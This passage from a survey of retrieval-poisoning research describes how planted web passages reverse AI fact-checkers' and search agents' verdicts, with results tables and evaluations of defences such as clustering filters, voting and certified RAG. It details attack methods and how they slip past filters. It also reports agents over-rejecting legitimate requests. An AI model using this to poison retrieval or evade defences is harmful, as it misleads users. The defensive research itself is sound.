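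A fact-checker that runs its own searches might split the Harnwick claim into three questions: whether the council voted on leaf blowers in 2021, what the result was, and who first reported a ban. A false passage about the ban would probably rank high in a search for the whole claim. Searching for the narrower questions should bring up other pages, perhaps including the minutes that the first search missed.

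Splitting a claim into smaller questions can also uncover its origin. He et al. give the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. Asking who first published the letter leads to Scoopertino, a satirical site. Human fact-checkers often refute false claims by tracing them to their origin.

The benefit depends on how often the individual questions go wrong. As a simplified model, suppose a system asks five questions, gets each one wrong with probability q, and follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong verdict is

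10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

Splitting nearly halves the error rate, to 16%, when q is 30%, but raises it to 68% when q is 60%. The errors are also unlikely to be independent if one person has planted passages for several of the questions. If all five answers are right or wrong together, splitting leaves the error rate unchanged.

Real systems usually let a model weigh the answers, because some questions, such as the result of the Harnwick vote, matter more than others, such as what residents thought of it. A claim with several parts is true only if every part is true, so one corrupted answer could turn "supported" into "refuted", while turning "refuted" into "supported" may take several. Tests should therefore report results for the two directions separately.

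### Two systems that split claims

He and colleagues compared two fact-checkers that run their own searches, InFact and DEFAME, with the simple system that searches only once. InFact, which won the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, writes its questions first, answers them one at a time and combines the answers. DEFAME uses what it has read to decide what to search for next. Each search returns five passages. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

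The table gives reversal rates for two attacks. PoisonedRAG, the older one, is by Zou and colleagues and targets the claim as a whole. Fact2Fiction, by He and colleagues, is designed to attack systems that split claims.

| Attack | Pool share | Simple system | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 1% | 42.4% | 33.5% | 35.8% |
| PoisonedRAG | 8% | 57.4% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| Fact2Fiction | 1% | 43.4% | 42.4% | 46.0% |
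| Fact2Fiction | 8% | 65.7% | 63.6% | 59.9% |

Splitting did weaken the older attack. At an 8% pool share, DEFAME and InFact had reversal rates 12 to 15 points lower than the simple system's. With about 270 claims per system, that gap is too large to attribute to chance. At a 1% share, the gap was 7 to 9 points, which is borderline.

Against the attack designed for them, the two systems did about as well as the simple one. At a 1% pool share, all three reversed on 42% to 46% of claims, and the remaining differences at 8% are within sampling error. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from the attacker not expecting the systems to split the claim. DEFAME still had a lower failure rate than the simple system, at 55.8% versus 68.3% with a 1% pool share and 74.7% versus 85.3% with 8%.

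Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The study also tested crude planted text that only asserted the desired verdict. On InFact, this text reversed 15% to 17% of verdicts, whether it made up 1% or 8% of the pool. Since the larger share made little difference, some of those verdicts might have changed on a second run even without planted text. Even if chance explained all the reversals from the crude text, about 30 points of the 46.0% would remain.

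GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards. He et al. report that their attack also worked when the fact-checkers used DeepSeek-V3 instead, but that model is also from 2024.

### What the retrieved shares show

At the 1% level, about eight planted passages per claim made up 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved but only 25.4% of what InFact retrieved. One likely explanation is that InFact collected more passages. Eight planted passages can make up two-thirds of a set of 12 but only a quarter of a set of 32. Asking more questions and collecting more passages dilutes a fixed number of planted ones, but this helps less as the attacker plants more. At 8%, or about 66 planted passages, they made up 82.7% of what InFact retrieved.

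DEFAME's 64.8% means its model read mostly false text, so we can learn little from its reversals about whether credible evidence can prevail. InFact's reversals are more worrying because its model read mostly clean text and reversed just as often. But 25.4% is an average over all its questions, so the planted passages could have filled the results for the question that decided the verdict and been absent from the rest.

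Another of the study's results supports that explanation. In a variant of the attack that made less use of InFact's published explanations, planted items made up 24.8% of what it retrieved, almost the same share as before, but the reversal rate fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Total share can't account for the 12-point drop, so it must matter which questions the planted passages reach. A test report should therefore give the planted share of the context for each question as well as the average. It should also count the refutations for each question, since the clean passages in these pools included distracting material.

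### Openness and security

The largest benefit He and colleagues found from the explanations a fact-checker publishes with its verdicts was the same 12.4 points. The benefit shrank when the attacker planted more evidence, and it was 3 points on InFact when that evidence made up 8% of the pool.

Publishing explanations therefore trades some security for openness. Without them, readers can't check a verdict and outsiders can't report a bad source. Withholding them wouldn't make the system safe either, since PoisonedRAG doesn't use them and still reversed 35.8% of InFact's verdicts at the 1% level. Hiding explanations would give up outside scrutiny for what looks like a modest gain in security.

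### An agent that can search again

Wu and colleagues also tried the ADMIT attack on ReAct agents, in which a language model alternates between reasoning about a claim and searching the collection. The agent can rephrase its query or search for something else when the evidence conflicts. The table compares the agents' reversal rates with those of GPT-4o when it simply received ten passages.

| Dataset | Agent, 1 planted per claim | Ten passages, 1 planted | Agent, 5 planted per claim | Ten passages, 5 planted |
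|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51% | 44% | 92% | 63% |
| HealthVer | 37% | 21% | 88% | 59% |
| SciFact | 65% | 48% | 94% | 82% |
| Climate-FEVER | 57% | 40% | 91% | 67% |

The agent did worse in all eight comparisons, but the comparisons are rough because the agent decided how much to read and may have seen fewer clean passages. In the agent test, the researchers also planted the passages for all 100 claims at once, but this made little difference because passages meant for one claim almost never turned up for another.

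Wu and colleagues think the agents' drive to finish the task leads them to give a definite answer when they should withhold judgment. One of the printed examples fits this, though it involved no planted evidence. An agent checking the claim that the television series *Stranger Things* is set in Bloomington, Indiana, searched once, read that the setting is the fictional town of Hawkins, and answered "refuted". One search was enough there, but an agent with this habit would also stop after one false report about Harnwick.

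### One false article at the top of the results

A model that already knows the answer can reject a false page without comparing any sources. Shah and Ozgur (2026) prevented this in *Synthetic Web* by inventing the facts. They used GPT-5 to create four small webs containing 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about 43% of them unreliable by design. They kept 587 questions after discarding those that GPT-5 could often answer without searching.

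Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one false article as the first result of the first search. Every search listed ten results, and the models could open any article and search again for up to 100 rounds. Their instructions were to be sceptical and to compare sources.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, one false article first |
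|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The published error margins, about one point either way, are too narrow because they were calculated as if ten runs of the same question were ten different questions. With 587 questions, the margin is closer to three or four points, still far smaller than a 47-point fall. The last two rows don't show the effect of false evidence, since those models could answer hardly any questions even without it. This is strange for o4-mini, which is newer than o1.

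The true articles stayed available throughout. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four true articles on different sites gave it as $2.5 million, and the planted article gave it as $8.7 million. In a run that Shah and Ozgur describe as typical, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. It needed to read more. In some runs GPT-5 did read five or six articles, including true ones, but it weighed them badly and still answered $8.7 million.

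The models searched about as much with the false article in their results as without it. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page reads per question with the article and 6.45 with ordinary results. More effort didn't always help, since one GPT-5 run made 162 calls and still put a series of events in the wrong order. The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so sending only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have missed many of the errors.

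People did far better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the invented webs, they scored 98% with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, so the evidence was good enough to settle the questions. The 93% must be some kind of average, since 50 single answers can't produce that score. People also answered each question under both conditions, so anyone who saw the ordinary results first might have remembered the right answer. But these weaknesses in the comparison are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

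Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models rely too heavily on the first result, but they did not test this hypothesis by placing the false article anywhere else. Another possible reason is that many of the questions required combining several articles, while the planted article might offer a complete answer. The false answer would then be easier to reach, wherever the planted article ranked.

### Stronger models with the truth in front of them

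A similar test of models newer than GPT-5 gave similar results. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark for deep research agents, which run long series of searches to answer hard questions. Four models did well with clean search results, but a single misleading document reduced their accuracy by 66.0 to 87.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest remaining accuracy, at 26.0%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 fell to 1.0%.

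In most of these failures, the model gave the specific false answer in the misleading document rather than abstaining or giving a confused answer. This happened on 73% to 98% of the tasks that the model had solved with clean results, depending on the model.

Poor retrieval can't explain GPT-5.4's errors, because a check of 100 tasks showed that it had retrieved both the true answer and the false one in all of them. It averaged 4.5 searches when the false document was present and 7.1 when it wasn't. The document apparently led it to stop searching early, whereas a person who notices that two sources disagree would normally look for a third.

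The agent's design made some difference. In a second framework, MiroFlow, accuracy started lower and fell less, from 70.0% to 22.0%. With either design, the agent still answered more than three-quarters of the questions incorrectly.

Searching more widely can also turn up accurate pages that mislead the model. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was working on. Across 12 pairings of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. The effect was stronger when the off-target document came later, which doesn't fit the idea that agents simply trust whatever they read first. For the Harnwick claim, such a document might be an accurate report that a neighbouring town banned leaf blowers. A filter that removes false pages would let it through, so the verifier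 has to check that each passage concerns the right place, date and event.

### When the planted page recommends a product

The results look much better in a study of shopping and service advice. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplement to take for diabetes. They replaced up to three of ten real Google results with planted pages promoting an invented brand. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended that brand, even with a caution.

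Each model faced six kinds of attack. Three used hidden text or misleading search summaries and rarely worked. The table gives success rates across all six kinds and across the three that presented false evidence openly.

| Model | All six attacks | One official-looking page | Three pages that agree | Three pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
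| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates in the first column, which range from 0.0% to 31.4%, are averages that include attacks that hardly worked on any model. The last three columns are more relevant to planted evidence, and they show that Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the invented brand in up to 73% of cases. Each cell in those columns covers 44 questions, so Sonnet's zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% for any one kind of attack.

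GPT-5.4-mini was one of the fact-checkers tested, but it also wrote the planted pages and judged the answers. Chen and colleagues checked whether this had helped it. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed. Opus also agreed with GPT-5.4-mini's judgments on another sample.

The number of searches a model ran didn't predict its resistance to planted evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches per question and had a success rate of 9.1%, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches. Chen and colleagues think that GPT-5.4-mini relied on information from its training, and that Sonnet detected signs of coordination among the planted pages and based its answers on the other pages.

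In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one planted page, 55% with two that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating one official-looking page two or three times made no difference, even though the copies took up as many places in the search results as the agreeing pages did. Gemini therefore wasn't simply counting pages. However, one attacker planted all the agreeing pages, so they were no more independent than the copies.

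Rank had no statistically significant effect either. The attack succeeded in 77% of cases when three agreeing pages were at the top, 64% when they were in the middle and 77% when they were at the bottom. Each position had only about 44 cases, so the test could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 points. The result still makes it less likely that first place alone caused GPT-5's collapse in *Synthetic Web*, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

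Some unsuccessful attacks still influenced the answer. When the planted pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the brand still moved a long way towards the attacker's message. A fact-checker could similarly keep the verdict "refuted" but present the false report as a serious possibility in its explanation, and neither the reversal rate nor the failure rate would include that change.

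The software around the model also mattered. Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with its default settings. The success rate of one official-looking page rose from 27% to 59% with Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 23% to 11% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A separate instruction to examine sources and require two or three independent ones lowered overall success by 7 to 11 points in the three models. No one could have predicted these results from the model alone, so builders should test the finished product, including its instructions.

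### The cost of caution

A system that rejected every unfamiliar thing would score perfectly in most of these tests. Chen and colleagues checked for wrongful rejections with ten requests for an add-on to OpenClaw, using ordinary search results with nothing planted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected OpenClaw, or the idea that it had such add-ons, in eight cases and gave no useful answer in any of them, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time.

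With planted pages, the models' positions were reversed. Sonnet never recommended the invented add-on, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. In 18 similar cases across three products, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented add-ons and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Yet GPT-5.4-mini had almost never endorsed an invented brand in the main test. It may have relied there on its knowledge of established brands, which would have helped little with add-ons to a recent product.

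The eight-in-ten figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. It may also be specific to OpenClaw, because Sonnet wrongly rejected nothing in three clean tests of another assistant and eight of ordinary developer tools. The requests involved consequential actions such as payroll and trading. When the researchers rewrote four of them so that the add-on could only read information, Sonnet stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

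A fact-checker can also wrongly reject a true claim because it is new and only a few pages mention it. If Harnwick really did ban leaf blowers last week, one local report might be the only evidence. Tests of resistance to planted evidence therefore need to include true claims supported by only a few honest sources, as well as false claims.

### Why the results differ so much

Model age does not fully explain why the results differ. *Synthetic Web* used older models than Chen and colleagues did, but the models in *DRNOISE* were about as recent as theirs and still failed badly. The two newer studies also rank the models differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the most accuracy of the four strong models in *DRNOISE*, but it was among the easiest to mislead about products in Chen and colleagues' study. GPT-5.4-mini was among the hardest to mislead in that study, yet the larger GPT-5.4 lost most of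 its accuracy in *DRNOISE*. The tasks must therefore account for much of the difference.

| Study | What the model had to produce | What it could know beforehand | Whether clean results contradicted the planted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | A verdict on a published claim | Possibly the claim and its fact-check | Not measured |
| Shah and Ozgur | One exact answer | Nothing about the facts | Yes, usually in several articles |
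| Chen and colleagues | A recommendation | Established products, but not the invented brand | Only indirectly, since no real page mentions the brand |

One difference is the model's prior knowledge. In *Synthetic Web*, the model had no prior information about the fine, so nothing in its training contradicted an article that stated a figure. A current model asked to recommend a password manager has been trained on text about the main ones, so it can detect that a supposed market leader is unfamiliar. A fact-checker will face both situations, since its training data may include a lot about an old rumour but nothing about yesterday's council meeting.

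A model asked to recommend a product can name a well-known one and ignore the planted page without deciding whether the page is false. If it is asked for the maximum fine, it has to choose between $2.5 million and $8.7 million or admit that it can't tell. Judging a claim is more like choosing the fine, because "supported" and "refuted" can't both be right. Sonnet endorsed none of the invented brands, but that doesn't show whether it would correctly refute a false claim.

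The last column of the table bears most directly on whether credible refutations protect a fact-checker. Chen and colleagues tested resistance without direct refutation, because real web pages couldn't contradict claims about a brand that didn't exist. *Synthetic Web* and *DRNOISE* made the truth available but produced the largest losses. Those losses don't show that refutations are useless, because both benchmarks also used hard questions on which models had little else to rely on. By contrast, NPR's August 2026 test of real chatbots used known propaganda that NewsGuard had already debunked, and the chatbots debunked it about three-quarters of the time.

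The newest models named in these studies of planted pages came out in spring 2026. Their successors may search more persistently or compare sources better, but builders should test this before relying on it. Good performance on clean evidence is a poor substitute for that test, with charts as well as text. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), misleading charts cut task success by more than 34 points on average across thirteen agents. The agents that did best with charts that weren't misleading weren't reliably the most resistant, and a general warning didn't eliminate the drop.

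### What to record in a test

When a fact-checker runs its own searches, the final verdict doesn't show where the process went wrong, so the tester needs a log of every query, list of results, page opened and intermediate answer. For each claim whose verdict the planted evidence reversed, the tester can then use the log to place the failure in one of three groups.

| What the log shows | Example | Where to look for a fix |
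|---|---|---|
| No credible refutation appeared in any search | The Harnwick minutes never came up | Sources, questions and queries |
| A refutation appeared in the results, but the system didn't open it | GPT-4o stopped after reading the false article | Rules for when to stop searching |
| The system read the refutation and followed the false page anyway | GPT-5 read true articles and answered $8.7 million | The way the verifier weighs evidence |

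A larger search allowance would do little for the second group, since the models in *Synthetic Web* rarely used the one they had. A fixed rule might work better. For example, the software could reject any verdict that rests on one source until it has run a search for contrary evidence. Such a rule would not help the third group.

Testers can also change one factor at a time when a fact-checker runs its own searches. *GPE* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, varies the proportion of planted material while keeping each claim and its correct label fixed. A tester can similarly vary a planted page's rank or the number of pages that agree with it. Repeat runs on clean evidence matter even more here, because an agent that chooses its own searches may search differently each time.

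Some builders may want a second agent to check the finished answer, as in a defence from *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), where an agent with its own search tool verifies a report claim by claim. That agent's search also needs testing, since it may find the same planted pages. Asking the first model to rate its own answer is a weaker check. Chen and colleagues report that when planted pages had led models to recommend a technology product, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at an average of 0.61 out of 1. A separate model that saw only the question and the answer rated them at 0.30.

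## Filtering passages and counting their votes

Builders can also add defences between retrieval and the verdict. A filter removes passages that look suspicious, and a vote limits how much any one passage can count. Most of these defences need only the text, so they work even when the system has no information about who published a passage or when.

These defences also act on every claim, including the great majority that nobody has targeted. Suppose an attacker plants one passage for one claim in a thousand, and the system retrieves ten passages per claim. A filter that catches 80% of planted passages and wrongly removes 5% of honest ones would remove about 500 honest passages and, on average, 0.8 planted ones per thousand claims. Tests therefore must measure how a defence affects ordinary claims as well as attacks, which many published tests don't do.

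### Filters for unusual writing

Perplexity measures how hard a language model finds it to predict a text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), where the model gave the i-th token the probability pᵢ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

A filter can drop passages whose perplexity is too high, on the assumption that planted text reads unnaturally. Some early attacks did use near-gibberish that happened to influence a model. But attackers now write their passages with language models, which tend to produce predictable text.

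Wu and colleagues tested the filter on each dataset with 100 ADMIT passages and 900 clean ones, and report an AUC of 0.23. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage looks stranger to the filter than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Here the clean passage looked stranger in about 77% of pairs. The filter flagged over 60% of clean passages and missed more than 80% of planted ones, so using it would have raised the share of false text in what the verifier read.

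Reversing the filter to drop the most predictable passages would have worked better on this data, but it would also remove a lot of carefully edited writing, and attackers could easily adjust to it. The exact figure needs some caution because Wu and colleagues name only a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but can't assign probabilities by itself. The general result is probably sound, because He and colleagues also found a large overlap between the perplexities of clean passages and passages planted by Fact2Fiction, their attack on fact-checkers that split claims.

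Another filter compares the wording of retrieved passages, assuming that most share vocabulary and that a planted one stands out. In the ADMIT test, pairs of planted passages shared at least as many words as pairs of clean ones. The planted passages discussed the same people and events as the clean ones, so their vocabulary did not stand out.

Fake-news classifiers look for a style that false stories share. Wu and colleagues tested FakeWatch, which its developers had trained on reports from credible outlets and stories flagged by fact-checkers. They gave it 500 planted and 500 clean passages from each dataset, and it labelled nearly all the planted ones as real. They did not train it further, and a classifier trained on ADMIT passages would surely do better on them. That training might not help against other attacks, since passages by different language models varied widely in style. A false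 report of a leaf-blower ban in Harnwick can also be written exactly like a true one, so a classifier given only the text may have nothing to detect.

Rewording the claim before searching is meant to avoid retrieving planted passages that match its original wording. He et al. found that this lowered Fact2Fiction's reversal rate from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact. PoisonedRAG's rates barely changed, staying at about 34% and 35%. Modern retrievers are built to match meaning, which rewording preserves, so they can still find the planted passages.

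### Removing clusters of similar passages

One attacker's passages may resemble one another more than honest passages do, because they all support the same story. He et al. tested a filter based on this assumption. For each search, it converts the retrieved passages into embeddings, divides them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and removes a group if its members are unusually close together. The table shows the results when planted evidence makes up 1% of the pool.

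| System and attack | Reversal rate, without → with filter | Failure rate, without → with filter | Context share, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% → 10.0% | 47.6% → 35.3% | 65.6% → 13.4% |
| DEFAME, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% → 26.0% | 55.8% → 47.2% | 64.8% → 46.2% |
| InFact, PoisonedRAG | 35.8% → 13.9% | 53.6% → 29.6% | 24.7% → 8.9% |
| InFact, Fact2Fiction | 46.0% → 26.6% | 65.3% → 47.5% | 25.4% → 21.4% |

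Clustering is the only text filter in the two fact-checking studies that clearly worked. On InFact, it reduced PoisonedRAG's reversals to about the rate that crude planted text achieved, some of which may be due to chance. Fact2Fiction did better against the filter, probably because its passages are written for several questions and so are less alike. Neither attack was designed to get past clustering, so the 26% doesn't measure what an attacker who knew about the filter would achieve.

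On DEFAME, failure rates fell much less than reversal rates. With PoisonedRAG, wrong verdicts other than reversals rose from 14% of claims to 25%. Many claims that the attack would have reversed apparently ended up undecided or labelled as conflicting, possibly because the filter removed good evidence along with the bad.

He and colleagues don't report how the filter affects claims without planted evidence. It may well do some damage, because honest accounts of one event also resemble one another. The Harnwick minutes and the two newspaper reports would probably form a tight group, and if the filter removed that group, it would delete the refutation. The filter also can't do much about a single planted passage, because there are no other planted passages for it to cluster with.

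### When a majority vote fails

Voting is meant to limit each false passage's influence to one vote, without identifying which passages are false. In its simplest form, the verifier judges the claim once for each passage, reading only that passage, and the most common verdict wins.

Wu and colleagues tested this form and two others, using GPT-4o as the verifier. The rates without a defense are the same as those for five planted passages among ten.

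| Dataset | No defence | Vote by passage | Vote by group | Most confident group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63% | 93% | 54% | 33% |
| HealthVer | 59% | 78% | 43% | 47% |
| SciFact | 82% | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Climate-FEVER | 67% | 87% | 48% | 43% |

Voting by passage raised the reversal rate on every dataset. The Harnwick claim shows how this can happen. Suppose five planted passages each report a ban, so all five count as votes for "supported". Among the five clean passages, the minutes and one newspaper report count as votes for "refuted". The other three are a council contact page, a guide to choosing a leaf blower and a report on noise complaints, and each is labelled "not enough information". The false verdict therefore wins by five votes to two.

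A verifier that reads all ten passages together might recognise that the minutes are a direct record of the vote, but here they count no more than any planted passage. Judging each passage alone also favours planted passages, which usually state their conclusion outright, over honest ones that may settle the claim only when combined with another. Even if all five clean passages had voted "refuted", the result would have been a tie, so a passage vote had almost no chance of succeeding in this test.

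The prospects are much better when only one of ten passages is planted. Suppose that two of the nine clean passages refute the claim and seven are undecided. If undecided votes count, "not enough information" wins with seven votes, against two for "refuted" and one from the planted passage. The user then misses a correct refutation, as they would without an attack. If the system ignores undecided votes, "refuted" wins by two to one.

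So the vote works when it ignores undecided passages and the passages that refute the claim when read alone outnumber the planted ones. The next table shows how often the vote would work with ten passages, assuming each clean passage independently has a fixed chance of refuting the claim and none wrongly supports it.

| Planted passages in ten | Each clean passage refutes 20% of the time | 40% of the time | 80% of the time |
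|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 93% | over 99% |
| 2 | 20% | 68% | over 99% |
| 3 | 3% | 29% | 97% |
| 4 | under 1% | 4% | 66% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are calculations rather than test results, and they assume that passages are independent, which real passages aren't. They show that the result depends heavily on how many clean passages address the claim, a number no ADMIT test recorded. A builder can measure that number by running each clean passage through the verifier by itself. Voting also counts copies of one story as separate votes.

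### Voting by groups and choosing by confidence

Voting by group reduces the advantage of planting many passages. Wu and colleagues sorted the ten passages into three groups by similarity, had GPT-4o judge each group, and took the majority verdict. If all the planted passages fall into one group, they get only one of the three votes. The reversal rates of 43% to 54% suggest that the planted passages often fell into two groups, or that GPT-4o reached the false verdict on a group that mixed planted passages with others.

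The last column of the voting results shows a method in which GPT-4o first wrote a passage from memory. The system then grouped that passage with the retrieved ones, had the model give each group a verdict and a confidence score, and adopted the verdict with the highest score. This assumes that the model knows something about the claim and is more confident in correct verdicts. The method did best on FEVER, whose claims come from popular Wikipedia pages that GPT-4o has very likely learned. It did no better than group voting on the health and science claims. With 100 claims per dataset, the 21-point difference on FEVER is convincing, but the differences on the other three datasets could be due to chance.

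That pattern fits the complaint in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) that existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the subject. If the claim were a rumour about yesterday's council meeting, for example, the passage GPT-4o writes from memory would be a guess, and the planted group might well have the highest confidence.

Wu and colleagues report only reversal rates for these defences. A method that answered "not enough information" to every claim would get the best possible rate, zero. Some of the improvement from grouping may come from giving that answer more often, and the reversal rates don't show how many correct verdicts any of the methods lost on claims without planted passages.

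### What a certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against particular attacks can't show whether a better attack would succeed. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by designing RobustRAG, a defence whose worst case they could calculate. It also reads passages separately, and works in four steps.

1. The system retrieves k passages and divides them into groups that don't overlap. A group can be a single passage.
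2. The model answers the question once for each group and sees nothing else, so a planted passage can affect only the answer for its own group.
3. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
4. The model writes a final answer from the keywords that appeared often enough, without seeing the passages again.

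Another version combines the groups while the model is writing. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when given each group separately. A probability can't exceed 1, so one corrupted group can change a word's total by at most 1.

For a given question and a fixed number of planted passages, the certificate guarantees that the answer stays correct whatever those passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. The main tests used one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues proved that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong.

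RobustRAG's correct answers to the other questions may also survive an attack, but there is no proof that they will. The defence cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and planted-instruction attacks from over 90% to about 10%. This is encouraging, but unlike the 38%, it holds only for the attacks that the researchers tried.

A fact-checker doesn't need the keyword step, because its verdicts are a short list of labels that it can count directly. Suppose that ten clean passages on the Harnwick claim, each read alone, produce four votes for "refuted", one for "supported" and five undecided. The system ignores undecided votes. In the worst case, a planted passage takes the place of a refutation and votes "supported", which changes the count from four to one to three to two. The verdict holds. With two planted passages, the count could become two to three, and the verdict flips. This claim therefore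 has a certificate for one planted passage but not for two. In general, with R votes for the winning verdict and S for its opposite, the verdict is safe against m planted passages if

R − S > 2m

A certificate of this kind rules out a change of verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. If the four votes come from honest but mistaken newspapers, the wrong verdict is just as stable. Xiang and colleagues can certify correctness only because their test questions come with known answers. For a new claim, a system can still treat a narrow margin as a warning, since a single planted passage could have decided a verdict that won by one vote.

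The builder also has to decide how many planted passages to allow for, and an attacker may plant more. Xiang and colleagues note that no method can guarantee a right answer from the passages alone unless useful clean passages outnumber planted ones. They consider small numbers of planted passages realistic for web search because an attacker would struggle to capture many top results. But in the test by He and colleagues, planted passages made up nearly two-thirds of what DEFAME retrieved, which is too many for any such guarantee.

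### The cost of reading passages separately

Some questions need facts from two passages, and a model that reads each passage separately may never connect them. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of such questions, with five planted passages per question. The attack succeeded only 1% of the time, but the system answered 5% of the questions correctly.

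That 5% is a poor guide to the method because it came from a strict setting. When Bin Munir and colleagues lowered the number of answers in which a keyword had to appear, accuracy on 30 questions reached 66.7%, and the attack succeeded on 3.3%. The strict setting also scored 53.3% in this smaller test, far above the earlier 5%, a discrepancy they report but can't explain. A builder should therefore tune a voting rule on claims like those the service receives before judging it. The extra computation is harder to avoid. With 50 retrieved passages, RobustRAG made 31 to 36 model calls per question.

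### Letting higher-ranked passages count for more

RobustRAG treats all passages equally. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that this wastes the information in search rankings, because search engine developers have spent decades making it hard for manipulated pages to reach the top. Their method has the main model answer from each document alone, then uses a smaller model to check every pair of answers for contradiction. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads that set together, so it can still combine facts from several documents.

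Finding the best set takes too long when there are many documents, so Shen and colleagues draw small samples in which more reliable documents are more likely to appear, and combine the results. Each document's sampling weight can come from its rank or from a separate reliability score.

They prove that the chosen set is very likely to contain no planted document if at most a fifth of the documents are planted, there are enough documents and the contradiction test makes few enough mistakes. If the test is perfect, the guarantee holds whenever fewer than half the documents are planted. With eight clean documents among ten, the test must wrongly report a contradiction between two clean answers less than 6.25% of the time. With forty among fifty, the limit is 1.25%. The model they use to detect contradictions is right about 91% of the time on a standard benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult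 one. Those scores differ slightly from the error rates in the proof, but they give little reason to assume that a real system would meet the conditions.

Irrelevant passages cause a further problem for fact-checking. The proof assumes that planted documents usually contradict clean ones, but an irrelevant clean page, such as a guide to choosing a leaf blower, contradicts no claim about the Harnwick vote. Suppose that the system retrieves two refutations, three planted reports of a ban and five irrelevant pages. Because the irrelevant pages are compatible with either side, the largest consistent set is the three planted reports plus the five irrelevant pages. The system therefore discards both refutations before the verifier sees them, even though fewer than half the passages are planted and the contradiction test has made no mistake. A builder would need to drop irrelevant passages first,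 and the method would still need more refutations than planted reports.

Using rank as a tie-breaker is reasonable when the search engine resists manipulation, but Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can influence it. In one test by Bin Munir and colleagues, which used an ordinary embedding-based retriever, a planted passage ranked first for every question when no defence was in place. Preferring higher-ranked passages there would have helped the attacker.

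*PRA-RAG* also takes samples of passages, but combines a model's internal representations of them instead of its written answers. Its default test retrieves eight passages and draws samples of three. Planted passages make up 20% of the eight, rounded down to one, and that passage appears in 37.5% of possible samples. With two planted passages, 64% of samples would contain at least one, so a defence that works in the default test could face a much harder problem with just one more planted passage.

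### Several filters in a row

The system in *TRIS* combines three filters to try to offset the weaknesses of each. One groups the retrieved passages by similarity, using a different encoder from the retriever's, and keeps the largest group. Another removes passages whose opening words closely repeat the question, a common sign of text written to be retrieved. The third has a language model answer the question from memory and removes passages that strongly contradict its answer, but keeps them if the model is uncertain.

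Bin Munir and colleagues tested TRIS on question answering, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 questions per dataset and five PoisonedRAG passages per question. The system retrieved 50 passages, so at most a tenth of them were planted.

| Measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
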